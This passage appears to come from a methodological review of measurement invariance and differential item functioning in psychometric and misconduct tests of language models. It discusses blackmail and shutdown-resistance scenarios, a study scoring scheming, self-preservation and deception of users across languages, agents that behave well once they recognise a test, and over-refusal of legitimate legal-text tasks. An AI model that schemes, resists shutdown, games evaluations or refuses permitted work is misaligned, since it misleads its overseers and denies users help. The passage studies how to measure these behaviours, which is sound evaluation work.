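Scores can differ even when scalar invariance holds. Juan Manuel Contreras, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, cites a finding by Xie and colleagues (2025) that language models' scores differed by 5–20% between translations of the same questionnaire item, and calls this a violation of invariance. That conclusion assumes that a model has the same disposition in every language.

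Full scalar invariance is rare in survey data. Researchers often settle for partial invariance, in which only some items have equal loadings and intercepts.

### How much loss of fit is too much

Chi-square grows with the number of respondents, so in a large enough sample even a trivial difference between loadings becomes significant. Most researchers therefore also look at the comparative fit index, or CFI. It compares the model with a baseline that treats all the items as unrelated:

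CFI = 1 − (χ² − df of the model) / (χ² − df of the baseline)

The degrees of freedom (df) are the number of facts about the data that the model could fail to match. A CFI of 1 means the model fits as well as would be expected if it were true.

In 2002, Cheung and Rensvold examined 20 fit indices on simulated data and recommended using the change in CFI, partly because it did not depend on sample size. Under the usual rule, a level of invariance holds if CFI falls by no more than 0.010 when researchers impose that level. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) applies this rule when comparing people's questionnaire answers with answers simulated by language models. It also requires that RMSEA, a measure of misfit per degree of freedom, rise by no more than 0.015.

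Whether a researcher accepts metric invariance can depend on the criterion. Suppose the baseline model's χ² exceeds its df by 1,000, and the configural model has a χ² of 30 with 20 df, which gives a CFI of 0.990. Constraining the loadings to be equal raises χ² to 45 and df to 25, which lowers the CFI to 0.980. The chi-square difference of 15 with 5 df has a p-value of about 0.01, so that test would reject metric invariance. The usual CFI rule would accept it, because it allows a fall of up to 0.010. *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance* (Meade, Johnson and Braddy) found that a much stricter limit of 0.002 performed well in simulations, and that limit would also lead a researcher to reject metric invariance here.

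Published results seem to reflect this choice. *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (Putnick and Bornstein, 2016) reviewed psychological studies and found that those reporting indices such as CFI tended to report higher levels of invariance. The cut-offs also come from Cheung and Rensvold's simulations, which compared only two groups. Nobody has shown that the same cut-offs suit a comparison of 20 prompts or 10 model versions.

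### Strict invariance and yes-or-no items

Strict invariance also requires each item's error variance to be the same in every condition. Wu, Li and Zumbo consider it necessary for comparing constructs between groups. Leitgöb and colleagues say that it doesn't directly affect comparisons of the latent variable's averages or associations, and that most applied studies don't test it.

Which view is right depends on how people use the scores. The factor model separates random error from θ, so unequal error does not bias a comparison of average θ. But unequal error matters to a developer that releases a model only if its score stays below a limit. Suppose the limit for the three scenarios is 13, and a model with a θ of 2 has an expected total of 10.6 in both conditions. The model exceeds the limit by chance in about 1% of tests if random error has a standard deviation of 1, and in about 21% if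 the standard deviation is 3.

Error variance also matters when each item has only two outcomes, as in most tests of misconduct. The usual model for such items assumes an unobserved continuous response that produces the behaviour whenever it crosses a threshold. The threshold plays the role of the intercept. Suppose an agent's inclination to blackmail in a given run equals its θ plus normally distributed error, and it blackmails when the result exceeds 2. With a θ of 1 and an error standard deviation of 1, it blackmails in 16% of runs. If the standard deviation rises to 2, the rate becomes 31%, although θ, the loading and the threshold are unchanged. More error moves any rate towards 50%. Meredith therefore argued that yes-or-no items work alike in every group only if the underlying responses are strictly invariant. For AI agents, a higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice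 of words more random, might increase the error.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends testing for equal thresholds when language models choose from a few ordered answers, and regards comparisons between groups as uninterpretable until the groups pass this test. It treats comparisons between prompts or model versions as a matter of reliability. But a researcher who infers from such a comparison that θ has changed also assumes equal thresholds.

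### Items worded in opposite directions

Researchers can check the configural level without a full factor analysis by using the opposite statements in personality questionnaires, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" for neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety). This is useful because there are far fewer language models than people to test.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this check to 56 models. They used 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one trait. Five came from a 300-item personality questionnaire, and 24 measured willingness to take risks. Each model counted as one respondent and answered each item in a new conversation, with randomness in its word choice switched off. Large samples of people had already taken the same tests.

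The researchers assumed that each answer has the form

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the answer scale, and k is +1 for a forward-worded item and −1 for a reverse-worded one. The new quantity, b, is response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item asks. Over many items the error averages out, so a respondent's average answers to the forward items (F) and the reverse items (R) are

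F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent with a θ of 4 and no bias averages 4 on the forward items (F) and 2 on the reverse items (R). A respondent with a θ of 3 and a bias of 1 averages 4 on both. A questionnaire with only forward items would give the two respondents the same score. With both kinds of item, (F − R)/2 is how far θ is above the midpoint m, and (F + R)/2 − m is the bias.

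The same reasoning shows how F and R should be related across many respondents. The constant 2m does not affect the covariance, so

Cov(F, R) = Cov(θ + b, b − θ) = Cov(θ, b) − Var(θ) + Var(b) − Cov(b, θ) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

The two mixed terms cancel, so the covariance of F and R is Var(b) − Var(θ), which is negative if respondents differ more in the trait than in response bias. If the trait and the bias are independent, F and R each have variance Var(θ) + Var(b). Their correlation is then ρ = (Var(b) − Var(θ)) / (Var(b) + Var(θ)), and response bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation between respondents.

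For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the 56 models. The formula turns these into bias shares of 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five personality traits, the share ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models. Five of the models gave the same number for every item, but without them the correlation for neuroticism was still +0.59.

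These results are strong evidence that the questionnaire lacks configural invariance between people and models. People who agree with "I worry about things" tend to reject "I keep my cool." Models that agree more with one kind of statement tend to agree more with the other, so the main difference between models' answers is not neuroticism. Without configural invariance, there is no point in testing whether the loadings or intercepts match.

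*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects to any use of factor models and invariance tests on language models, because data from different human populations often fail them too. This objection is reasonable against conclusions based on poor fit alone, but weaker against Meyer and colleagues, who compared the signs of correlations and found a clear negative relationship in people on every trait.

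The bias share also has a limitation, because it depends on how much respondents differ in the trait. If response bias has a standard deviation of 0.4 in two populations, and the trait has a standard deviation of 1.2 in one and 0.2 in the other, the bias shares are 10% and 80%. Developers train most assistants towards a similar character, so a high share could partly mean that models have similar traits. But many models were also more biased than the typical person in absolute terms. Even the ten proprietary models, which were less biased than the open-weight ones, had about twice the typical human bias on openness and extraversion, though they matched the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness.

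Training models to be agreeable does not seem to explain the bias, since some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement. Among the open-weight models, size made little difference.

### Why one-sided tests look reliable

Researchers often take strong correlations between items as a sign that a test measures one thing. Meyer and colleagues found that, for language models, the strength of these correlations depended almost entirely on the proportion of reverse-worded items. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between that proportion and the average correlation between items was −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people. When all or nearly all items were worded in the same direction, Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally consider good or excellent. When the directions were balanced, the items were hardly correlated, and on one task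 alpha fell to −0.52.

This pattern follows from the response model. Researchers first flip the scores on reverse-worded items so that a high score always means more of the trait. Two items worded in the same direction then have covariance Var(θ) + Var(b), and two worded in opposite directions have Var(θ) − Var(b). If the AI models tested hardly differ in the trait, bias makes same-direction pairs positively related and opposite-direction pairs negatively related. A ten-item test with only forward items then has 45 positive pairs, while a balanced one has 20 positive and 25 negative pairs, which nearly cancel.

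Using behavioural tasks instead of questionnaires did not solve the problem. In one type of task, models chose between gambles labelled A and B. A model that likes risk should choose A when A is riskier and B when B is riskier, but many models favoured one label. The average response bias was 0.51 across the risk instruments, compared with 0.30 for the personality traits. One of the gambling tasks is weaker evidence than the others because the label of the risky option depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. A model that took risks to avoid losses but not to make gains, as people often do, would have seemed to prefer one label.

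### Reversed items in tests of goals

In many goal-relevant tests, a model can misbehave only by taking an action, such as sending an email in the blackmail scenario. A model that readily uses its tools may therefore score higher than one that tends to wait, even if the two care equally about avoiding shutdown. Adding more scenarios of the same kind would not help. Their scores would agree, but that agreement could come from differences in readiness to act rather than in concern about shutdown.

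In a reversed item, doing nothing would be the misconduct. For instance, an agent might learn that its replacement will go ahead only if the agent forwards a message. Suppose one agent acts in 60% of scenarios where action is wrong and in 40% of those where inaction is wrong, so its misconduct rate is 60% in both. Another agent acts in 60% of both kinds, so its misconduct rates are 60% and 40%. A test with only the first kind of scenario would give both agents a misconduct rate of 60%, while a test with equal numbers of both kinds would give the first agent 60% and the second 50%.

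Balance also helps when we compare conditions. Suppose a new scaffold makes the first agent act 20 percentage points more often in every scenario. Its misconduct rate rises to 80% where action is wrong and falls to 40% where inaction is wrong. The average across both kinds of scenario stays at 60%, but the one-sided test shows a 20-point rise that has nothing to do with the agent's goals.

Meyer and colleagues did not study misconduct by agents, so it is unknown how much of the variation in such tests comes from readiness to act. Balanced scenarios would also be harder to write than balanced questionnaire items, since failing to forward a message may take less resolve than threatening someone. Balancing would remove only biases that favour the same response in both kinds of scenario. Meyer and colleagues note that a wish to give socially desirable answers pushes forward and reverse items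 in opposite directions, as a trait does. Similarly, if an agent recognised the test and therefore behaved well in every scenario, its misconduct rate would fall on both kinds of item, and the balanced test would wrongly show a safer disposition.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Human questionnaires contain questions about parties and worries, so they may have failed only because those questions don't suit language models. Contreras therefore wrote 240 statements about things language models do, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." About half were reverse-worded. Twenty-five models from 17 developers rated how well each statement described them, 30 times each. The analysis weighted the repeated runs so that each model counted as one respondent.

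One hundred of the statements fell into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The groups were almost the same when he analysed the two halves of the runs separately, with a similarity of at least 0.957 on an index where 1 means identical loadings up to scale. Both halves came from the same 25 models answering the same prompt, so this shows that the pattern is repeatable but not that it would hold in other conditions. In a harder test, he left out one developer's models at a time. The structure mostly held, but the similarity for verbosity fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models.

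A statistical model that assigned each statement to a single group fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.528 against a conventional minimum of 0.90 or 0.95. Allowing statements to belong to several groups raised the CFI only to 0.646. Contreras regards poor fit as typical of broad personality questionnaires and relies on the repeated grouping instead. The repeated grouping is a reasonable description of how these 25 AI models answer, but a weak basis for testing metric and scalar invariance in other conditions.

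Contreras also wrote 60 items that described a situation and asked the model to choose among four responses. These items targeted the same characteristics as the direct statements, but the correlation between models' scores on the two formats averaged −0.067. On average, then, a model's rank on one format poorly predicted its rank on the other.

To compare the questionnaire with behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests and had 151 people rate a sample of 300. The correlation between self-description and human ratings averaged 0.09 across the five characteristics, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, though with only 25 models the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The human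 ratings were noisy, but Contreras estimated that they were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78.

Response bias probably does not explain this failure. Within each of the five groups, forward and reversed items differed by at most 0.22 points on the five-point scale, although boldness and verbosity had few reversed items left. So a questionnaire can have relevant questions, consistent answers and little response bias, but still fail to predict behaviour.

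Three language models also rated all 2,500 replies. For responsiveness, models' self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with these ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04). If it is real, a researcher who checked the questionnaire against the language models' ratings alone would have wrongly concluded that it predicts how responsive people find a model.

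## Finding the items that behave differently

A test can fail metric or scalar invariance because of one or two items, while the others behave the same way in both conditions. To find those items, researchers test for differential item functioning (DIF), in which an item's results depend on the condition even at the same level of θ. The methods come from research on exam fairness, and researchers began applying them to language models around 2025.

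### Fairness in exams

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American organisation that produces admissions and licensing tests, checks its questions for differential item functioning (DIF). Zieky (2003) explains in *A DIF Primer* that two groups of candidates may perform differently on a question because they differ in the knowledge it tests or because of something about the question itself. ETS therefore compares people from the two groups who have about the same total score. For example, questions on military subjects tend to be harder for women than for men with the same score. ETS keeps such questions out of general skills tests, although a history test still needs some about wars.

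A question with DIF can still be fair. In a licensing test for nurses, women may find a question about breast cancer easier than men with the same score do, but the question is fair if every nurse should know the answer. DIF can also come from poor matching. If a mathematics test has many algebra questions and few on geometry, candidates with equal totals are matched mainly on algebra, and the geometry questions may show DIF only because the groups differ in geometry ability. A misconduct test with nine email scenarios and one coding scenario would have the same problem.

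### The item response curve

Item response models describe how the probability of a behaviour depends on the latent variable. In the two-parameter model,

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where P is the probability that a respondent at level θ shows the behaviour. The difficulty b is the level of θ at which that probability is 50%. In a blackmail scenario, it is how strong the disposition must be for an agent to blackmail in half of its runs. The discrimination a sets how steeply the curve rises. The log-odds of the behaviour are a(θ − b), which is a straight line in θ with loading a and intercept −ab.

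Suppose a is 1 and an agent's θ equals b, so it blackmails in 50% of runs. If a new wording lowers b by one unit, θ − b becomes 1 and the rate rises to 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. An agent whose θ was three units above the original b would go from 95% to 98%, although the log-odds rise by 1 in both cases.

A change in b alone produces uniform DIF, which shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every θ. A change in a produces non-uniform DIF, where the size of the shift depends on θ. If b is 0 and a rises from 1 to 2, the rate for an agent with a θ of 1 rises from 73% to 88%, but the rate for one with a θ of −1 falls from 27% to 12%. With equal numbers of both agents, the average rate stays at 50%.

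### The Mantel–Haenszel procedure

The best-known DIF procedure compares the odds of a behaviour in two conditions among respondents with similar scores, then combines the comparisons into one odds ratio. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published it in 1959 for studies of disease, and Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer adapted it to exam questions in the 1980s.

Suppose evaluators give a misconduct test to a set of models under conditions A and B, and want to check one of its scenarios. They first divide the models into low and high scorers by how often the models misbehave in the other scenarios. They then count how many runs of the scenario being checked show misconduct.

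| Score on other scenarios | Condition | Behaviour | No behaviour | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |
| Low | B | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| High | A | 60 | 40 | 1.50 |
| High | B | 80 | 20 | 4.00 |

At both levels, the odds of the behaviour are 2.67 times as high in B as in A. To combine the levels, the evaluators multiply the number of B runs with the behaviour by the number of A runs without it, and divide by the total number of runs at that level. This gives 40 × 80/200 = 16 for low scorers and 80 × 40/200 = 16 for high scorers, or 32 in total. They then do the same with the B runs without the behaviour and the A runs with it, which gives 60 × 20/200 = 6 and 20 × 60/200 = 6, or 12 in total. The common odds ratio is 32/12, or 2.67.

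To test whether chance could explain the result, they calculate how many A runs would show the behaviour if the conditions did not matter. Low scorers show it in 60 runs altogether, so 30 should be in A, and high scorers show it in 140, so 70 should be in A. The observed counts are 20 and 60, a total shortfall of 20. The Mantel–Haenszel chi-square statistic, which compares this shortfall with the variation expected by chance, is about 18, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

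ETS converts the odds ratio to its own scale by taking the natural logarithm and multiplying by −2.35. An odds ratio of 2.67 has an absolute value of about 2.3 on this scale. A question goes into category C, for the largest differences, if this absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.0, and this scenario meets both conditions. Test assemblers may use a category C question only if the test needs it and reviewers judge that the difference does not reflect bias. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the category C rule often misses DIF even in large samples.

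These calculations treat all 400 runs as independent. If the 200 runs at each level came from only ten models, runs of the same model would tend to have similar results, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the calculated uncertainty.

Matching matters because the two conditions may involve different models. Suppose the scenario works identically in A and B, with rates of 20% for low scorers and 60% for high scorers. If A has 150 runs by low scorers and 50 by high scorers, and B has 50 and 150, the overall rates are 30% in A and 50% in B. The common odds ratio is still 1, because the whole gap comes from the difference between the models.

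### Logistic regression

The Mantel–Haenszel procedure can miss non-uniform DIF. Suppose high scorers in condition B show the behaviour in 40 runs out of 100 instead of 80. The first total becomes 16 + 8 = 24 and the second 6 + 18 = 24, so the common odds ratio is 1, even though condition B doubles the rate among low scorers and cuts it by a third among high scorers.

Logistic regression can detect this pattern. Evaluators fit the equation

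log-odds of the behaviour = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG

where S is the matching score and G is 0 for condition A and 1 for condition B. They fit it first with S alone, then add G, then add the product SG, and use a chi-square test at each step to see whether the fit has improved. An improvement from adding G indicates uniform DIF, and one from adding SG indicates non-uniform DIF.

If S is 0 for low scorers and 1 for high scorers, the original table gives β₁ = 1.79, β₂ = 0.98 and β₃ = 0. The exponential of β₂ is the odds ratio of 2.67, and a β₃ of zero means that the DIF is uniform. In the altered example, β₃ is −1.79, which cancels β₁. Both groups of models then show the behaviour in 40% of runs in condition B, so in that condition the scenario no longer reflects whatever the other scenarios measure.

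The quality of the matching score limits the accuracy of both methods. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, note that a total score contains all the information about θ if every item has the same discrimination. If discriminations differ, respondents with the same total may have different values of θ, and an item without DIF can appear to have it.

### Anchor items

The items in the matching score serve as anchors, and the analysis assumes that they behave the same way in both conditions. Wallin and Huang show what happens when an anchor does not. Five items have equal discriminations, and average θ is the same in both conditions. In the second condition, the log-odds at a given θ are unchanged for the first three items, 0.6 higher for the fourth and 0.8 higher for the fifth. The last column shows the results when an analyst mistakenly uses the fifth item as the anchor.

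| | True change | Change inferred with item 5 as anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Item 2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Item 3 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Item 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Item 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average θ | 0 | 0.8 |

The unsound item now looks sound, the three sound items look unsound, and θ appears to have risen. Both columns predict exactly the same answers, so more data would not reveal the mistake.

Choosing anchors is therefore circular, because the analyst must already know which items are sound to find the unsound ones. To deal with this, ETS runs a preliminary analysis, removes suspicious items from the matching score and runs the analysis again. Zwick found that this refinement detects more DIF when most of it favours the same group but can detect less when the DIF is balanced between groups. She still recommends refinement when the pattern of DIF is unknown. Other procedures repeat the removal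 until the set of anchors stops changing, but the final set can still contain unsound items. As *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* points out, such procedures assume that a fairly large set of sound items exists.

The right number of anchors is also unsettled, and *Anchor Point Selection* lists it among the questions that research has not yet answered satisfactorily. More anchors link the two scales more precisely, but they also make it more likely that an unsound item is included.

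Some methods work without named anchors by assuming that most items are sound. In the example, this means treating the median change as zero. The median of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 is 0, so the method recovers the true column. If four of the five items had risen by 0.8, the median would be 0.8, and the method would give a higher θ and flag the one item that had not changed.

Assuming that most items work the same way across conditions is a serious risk in tests of AI goals, because a change of condition often affects most items in the same direction. For example, a sentence that gives an agent permission to break rules could raise misconduct in nearly every scenario. A method that relies on this assumption would then show a stronger disposition even if the agent's goals had not changed.

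Comparisons between pairs of items don't depend on the choice of anchor. In both columns of the table, the fifth item has risen by 0.2 relative to the fourth and by 0.8 relative to the first. Evaluators can therefore tell that two items have changed relative to each other, but not which of them caused the change.

Evaluators testing an AI can also avoid the need for anchors by defining θ as a property of the weights. If the same weights take the test in both conditions, θ is the same in both, so any change in an item beyond chance is DIF. Evaluators who want to allow for the condition affecting the disposition still need anchors.

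### Translation as a test case

Researchers have studied translation in more detail than most other changes of condition, and the largest DIF analysis of language models is about translation. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested more than 100 models on two benchmarks translated from English. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and their version of Global MMLU has 400 knowledge questions in seven. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems.

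The researchers allowed a model's ability to differ between languages, so they needed anchor items. They estimated each item's difficulty separately in every language, ranked the items, and chose as anchors the quarter whose ranks varied least across languages. They then tested whether each remaining item was easier or harder, relative to the anchors, than it was in English.

On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items showed DIF. For those items, the difference was about 38 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer for a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty. In MMLU, the share of items with DIF was between 21% and 27% for Spanish, French, German, Chinese and Japanese, but 69% for Swahili. In MGSM, it ranged from 34% to 63% and was highest for Swahili and Telugu.

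These percentages depend on the choice of anchors. For MGSM, the 48% covers only the 187 tested items, which were by design less stable than the 63 anchors. If all the anchors were sound, about 36% of the whole benchmark showed DIF. A translation that made every item harder by the same amount would also have shifted the anchors, so the change would have shown up as lower ability instead of DIF.

Discrimination was much less stable across languages than difficulty. On a measure of agreement where 1 means identical rankings in all languages, MGSM items had a value of 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination in the two-parameter model. Estimation error does not seem to explain the low figure. When Dhar and colleagues divided the models into two halves within one language, the discrimination estimates from the two halves correlated at 0.61 on average, compared with only about 0.10 between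 languages.

Discrimination corresponds to the loading, so these results cast doubt on metric as well as scalar invariance. Dhar and colleagues did not test individual items for differences in discrimination, because they found no set of items stable enough to use as anchors. Their DIF test also assumes that all items discriminate equally, so some of the shifts that appear to be in difficulty may be changes in discrimination.

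Their conclusion that items on science, technology and mathematics are reliably more stable across languages needs qualification. They based it on the difficulty rankings of those items, which were more similar across languages, but this subject group also had the highest share of items with DIF (45%, compared with 24% in the humanities). Similar rankings therefore don't guarantee that individual items work alike.

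Because the problems lie in particular items, developers can retranslate or remove those items. This is harder in a test of disposition than in a capability test. A mathematics problem has the same correct answer in every language, but threatening an employer or disobeying an instruction may not mean quite the same thing in Japanese as in English.

### Dispositions in two languages

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* gave nine models seven questionnaires on personality and moral attitudes in Chinese and English, five times in each language. In Chinese, the models tended to score higher on loyalty, respect for authority and social dominance, and lower on fairness and agreeableness. The differences were concentrated in certain items and varied from one model to another.

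These item differences are not strict evidence of DIF, because the researchers did not match models on the traits, and nine models would be too few for matching to work well. The differences could come from the translations, or the models could really express different attitudes in the two languages. Some of each model's profile still carried over from English to Chinese. A classifier trained on the models' English answers was up to 78% accurate at identifying which of the nine had given a set of Chinese answers, compared with 11% for guessing.

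Missing answers make the scores harder to compare. The researchers asked each question up to five times and recorded no answer if none of the replies matched an option. This happened for 17.2% of items in English and 9.5% in Chinese. For Kimi-K2 the figures were 34.1% and 6.5%, so its English scores were averages over about two thirds of the items and its Chinese scores were averages over nearly all of them. If it would have scored low on the items it left unanswered in English, its English averages would be too high, even if its attitudes were the same in both languages.

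Questionnaire scores also vary with language. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) compared models' scores in other languages with their English scores and found the largest difference, 20.2%, in Arabic, on a scale about basing one's self-worth on God's love. Japanese and Chinese scores on one part of a perfectionism scale were about 9% higher than in English. The Arabic result is hard to interpret because Arabic text may contain more religious expressions than English text, and models may be reproducing these expressions without valuing religion more.

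### Refusals and scheming across languages

Tests of what models do are more relevant to goals than questionnaires. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) examined models' refusals to summarise or translate criminal-law texts. Two models, Llama and GPT-OSS, refused more often when the instruction was in the language of the source text than when it was in the output language. This raised the odds of refusal by a factor of about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. On the ETS scale these would be about 1.1 and 2.2, so the difference for GPT-OSS is as large as a category C difference. If GPT-OSS refused 5% of requests with instructions in the output language, it would refuse about 12% with instructions in the source language.

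The text and the task stayed the same, so differences in the material cannot explain this result. The result also means that evaluators who translate only the instruction, or only the documents, could get different refusal rates from the same model.

In *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B for scheming, the covert pursuit of harmful aims while appearing cooperative. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model plays out a scenario with the model under test and another grades the transcript. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged about 2.1 out of 10 in English and Chinese and between 2.6 and 3.2 in Spanish, Arabic, Portuguese and Vietnamese, whose combined average was 34.2% higher. Truong and colleagues suggest that safety training carries over less well to languages that are rarer in the model's training data,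 although they had to estimate how common each language was.

If a single disposition to scheme had become stronger, scores should have risen in all five categories that make up the average. They did not all rise, which casts doubt on a general increase in scheming.

| | English | Chinese | Spanish | Arabic | Portuguese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
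| Self-serving bias | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Emotional manipulation | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Deception of the user | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Encouraging delusions | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

Self-preservation accounts for much of the gap between the two groups of languages, which falls from 34% to about 18% without this category. The self-preservation score was at the minimum in Arabic, though Arabic belongs to the group expected to score higher, and reached 4.4 in Vietnamese. These scores may also come from very few scenarios, since they are all multiples of 0.2, as averages of five whole numbers would be.

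The study shows that scores on this test vary with language in one model, but it does not establish how much of the variation comes from the model's disposition. The model playing out the scenario may press harder in one language than in another, and the grading model may judge the same conduct differently. Truong and colleagues checked ten grades in each language by hand and found them reasonable, but language instructors checked only the Chinese and Spanish translations.

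Language can also change the apparent effect of an intervention. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026; also known as *Alignment Backfire*) reports simulations in which safety instructions lowered an index of harmful group behaviour by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese.

Unequal intercepts could not produce this reversal, because they do not affect before-and-after differences. Unequal loadings could change the size of the effect but not its direction, provided that a higher θ raises the index in both languages. So either the instructions had opposite effects in the two languages, or the index measures something different in Japanese. It might, for example, count polite indirectness as suppressing dissent. Fukui found the English improvement in all three model families tested, but the Japanese reversal in only some models. Since the same index was used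 for all of them, this is some evidence that the index alone is not at fault.

### Thousands of prompts as groups

Ordinary DIF methods compare two or a few groups, but evaluators may want to compare thousands of prompts. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, introduces a method for this purpose, PrismEval. PrismEval treats every combination of prompt features as a group, and the dissertation uses it to analyse the answers of five open-weight models under 6,005 combinations.

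The answers come from *DOVE*, a public dataset of more than 250 million prompt variations and model outputs. Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) built it by changing features of existing benchmark prompts that should not matter, such as the wording of the instructions, the punctuation between parts of the prompt and the symbols that label the answer options.

PrismEval estimates a main effect for each prompt feature and treats what remains as random variation specific to an item. Estimating a separate difficulty for every item under each of 6,005 prompts would take far more parameters. Suppose labelling the options with Roman numerals lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.3, and a new instruction raises them by 0.2. The main effects predict a fall of 0.1 when both changes apply. If the log-odds for one item fall by 1.5, that is 1.4 more than predicted, which suggests the item is unusually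 sensitive to the combination.

In the analysis, scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were consistently more sensitive to it than others. Only a small set of tasks had unusual shifts in difficulty, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in the tasks. This is encouraging for comparisons between models under one prompt, because a shift that is the same for every item and model doesn't change the differences between models. But sensitivity differed between models, so their ranking could still depend on the prompt.

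The dissertation notes that a prompt can change both a task's difficulty and the AI model's capability. A statistical model of this kind needs an assumption to separate the two, such as that the item-specific shifts average zero. This assumption serves the same purpose as an anchor.

PrismEval has so far been a tool for capability tests, but evaluators could apply the same approach to tests of AI goals. The prompt features might include a stated goal, a threat of replacement and permission to break rules. The method could show in which scenarios each feature has an unusual effect. If a feature raised misconduct in every scenario, the method alone could not determine whether the feature had changed the agent's goal.

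### A response curve for propensities

The two-parameter curve assumes that more of the latent variable always makes the scored outcome more likely. This suits capability, but not a propensity for which both too much and too little lead to failure. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore replace the single difficulty with a band that has a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂:

P = A × 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b₁))) × 1/(1 + exp(−a(b₂ − θ)))

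P is the probability of success on the task. The first fraction rises with θ and the second falls, so their product peaks in the middle of the band. The constant A raises the peak to 1, because otherwise a narrow band would have a lower peak than a wide one. The model also makes the slopes steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability at each limit close to 50%.

In one of their examples, a model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500. With θ as risk aversion, the band runs from −3 to 1. The table compares this curve with an ordinary capability curve that has a difficulty of −3 and the same slope, 1.65, which the statistical model gives for this band when *a* starts at 1.

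| θ | Capability curve | Propensity curve |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 4% | 4% |
| −3 | 50% | 54% |
| −1 | 96% | 100% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 54% |
| 3 | above 99.9% | 4% |

The curves are similar up to the middle of the band and then separate. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the second fraction approaches 1, which leaves the capability curve.

A hill-shaped curve complicates the search for DIF. A success rate of 54% on this item fits a θ of −3 or of 1, so a reckless model and an overcautious one can have the same score. Matching models on total successes would then put them in the same group. Evaluators can avoid this by scoring the behaviour itself, such as how much risk a model takes, or by including items with different bands. In a blackmail test, where the score already counts the behaviour, the ordinary curve may be adequate.

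Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have GPT-4.1 assign a band to each item using a written rubric, rather than estimating the bands from many models' answers. This puts every model on the same scale without anchors, and they can estimate a model's θ from its answers alone. But the method assumes that an item's band is the same in every condition. If a new prompt changed how an item works, that would appear as a change in θ.

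They tested 12 models on four propensities: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion and a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. System prompts pushed each model towards one end or the other in seven steps. For most combinations of model and propensity, the estimated θ had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the prompted level. The correlation for introversion was lower in some models, and only 0.12 in Nemotron.

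The close correlations show that the estimates respond to instructions, but the prompts may have changed how a model read the question rather than its disposition. Prediction on other tasks is a stronger test. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, first from the capabilities the question required, then from those capabilities and the question's propensity bands. They measured accuracy as the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On six existing benchmarks, adding propensities raised that chance by 0.019 when the program had not seen the benchmark, a small but statistically significant gain. When it had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015 and not significant.

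## Wording and instructions in tests of harmful behaviour

A test of an AI's goals should give the same result after some changes of wording but not others. If an agent resists shutdown because its goal is to keep running, it should resist about as often when testers change the date in the scenario or the punctuation of the prompt, but less when they remove the threat of shutdown or make it clear that resistance cannot work. A test is not invariant if its scores change with the punctuation. If removing the threat has no effect on the scores, the test is probably measuring something other than that goal.

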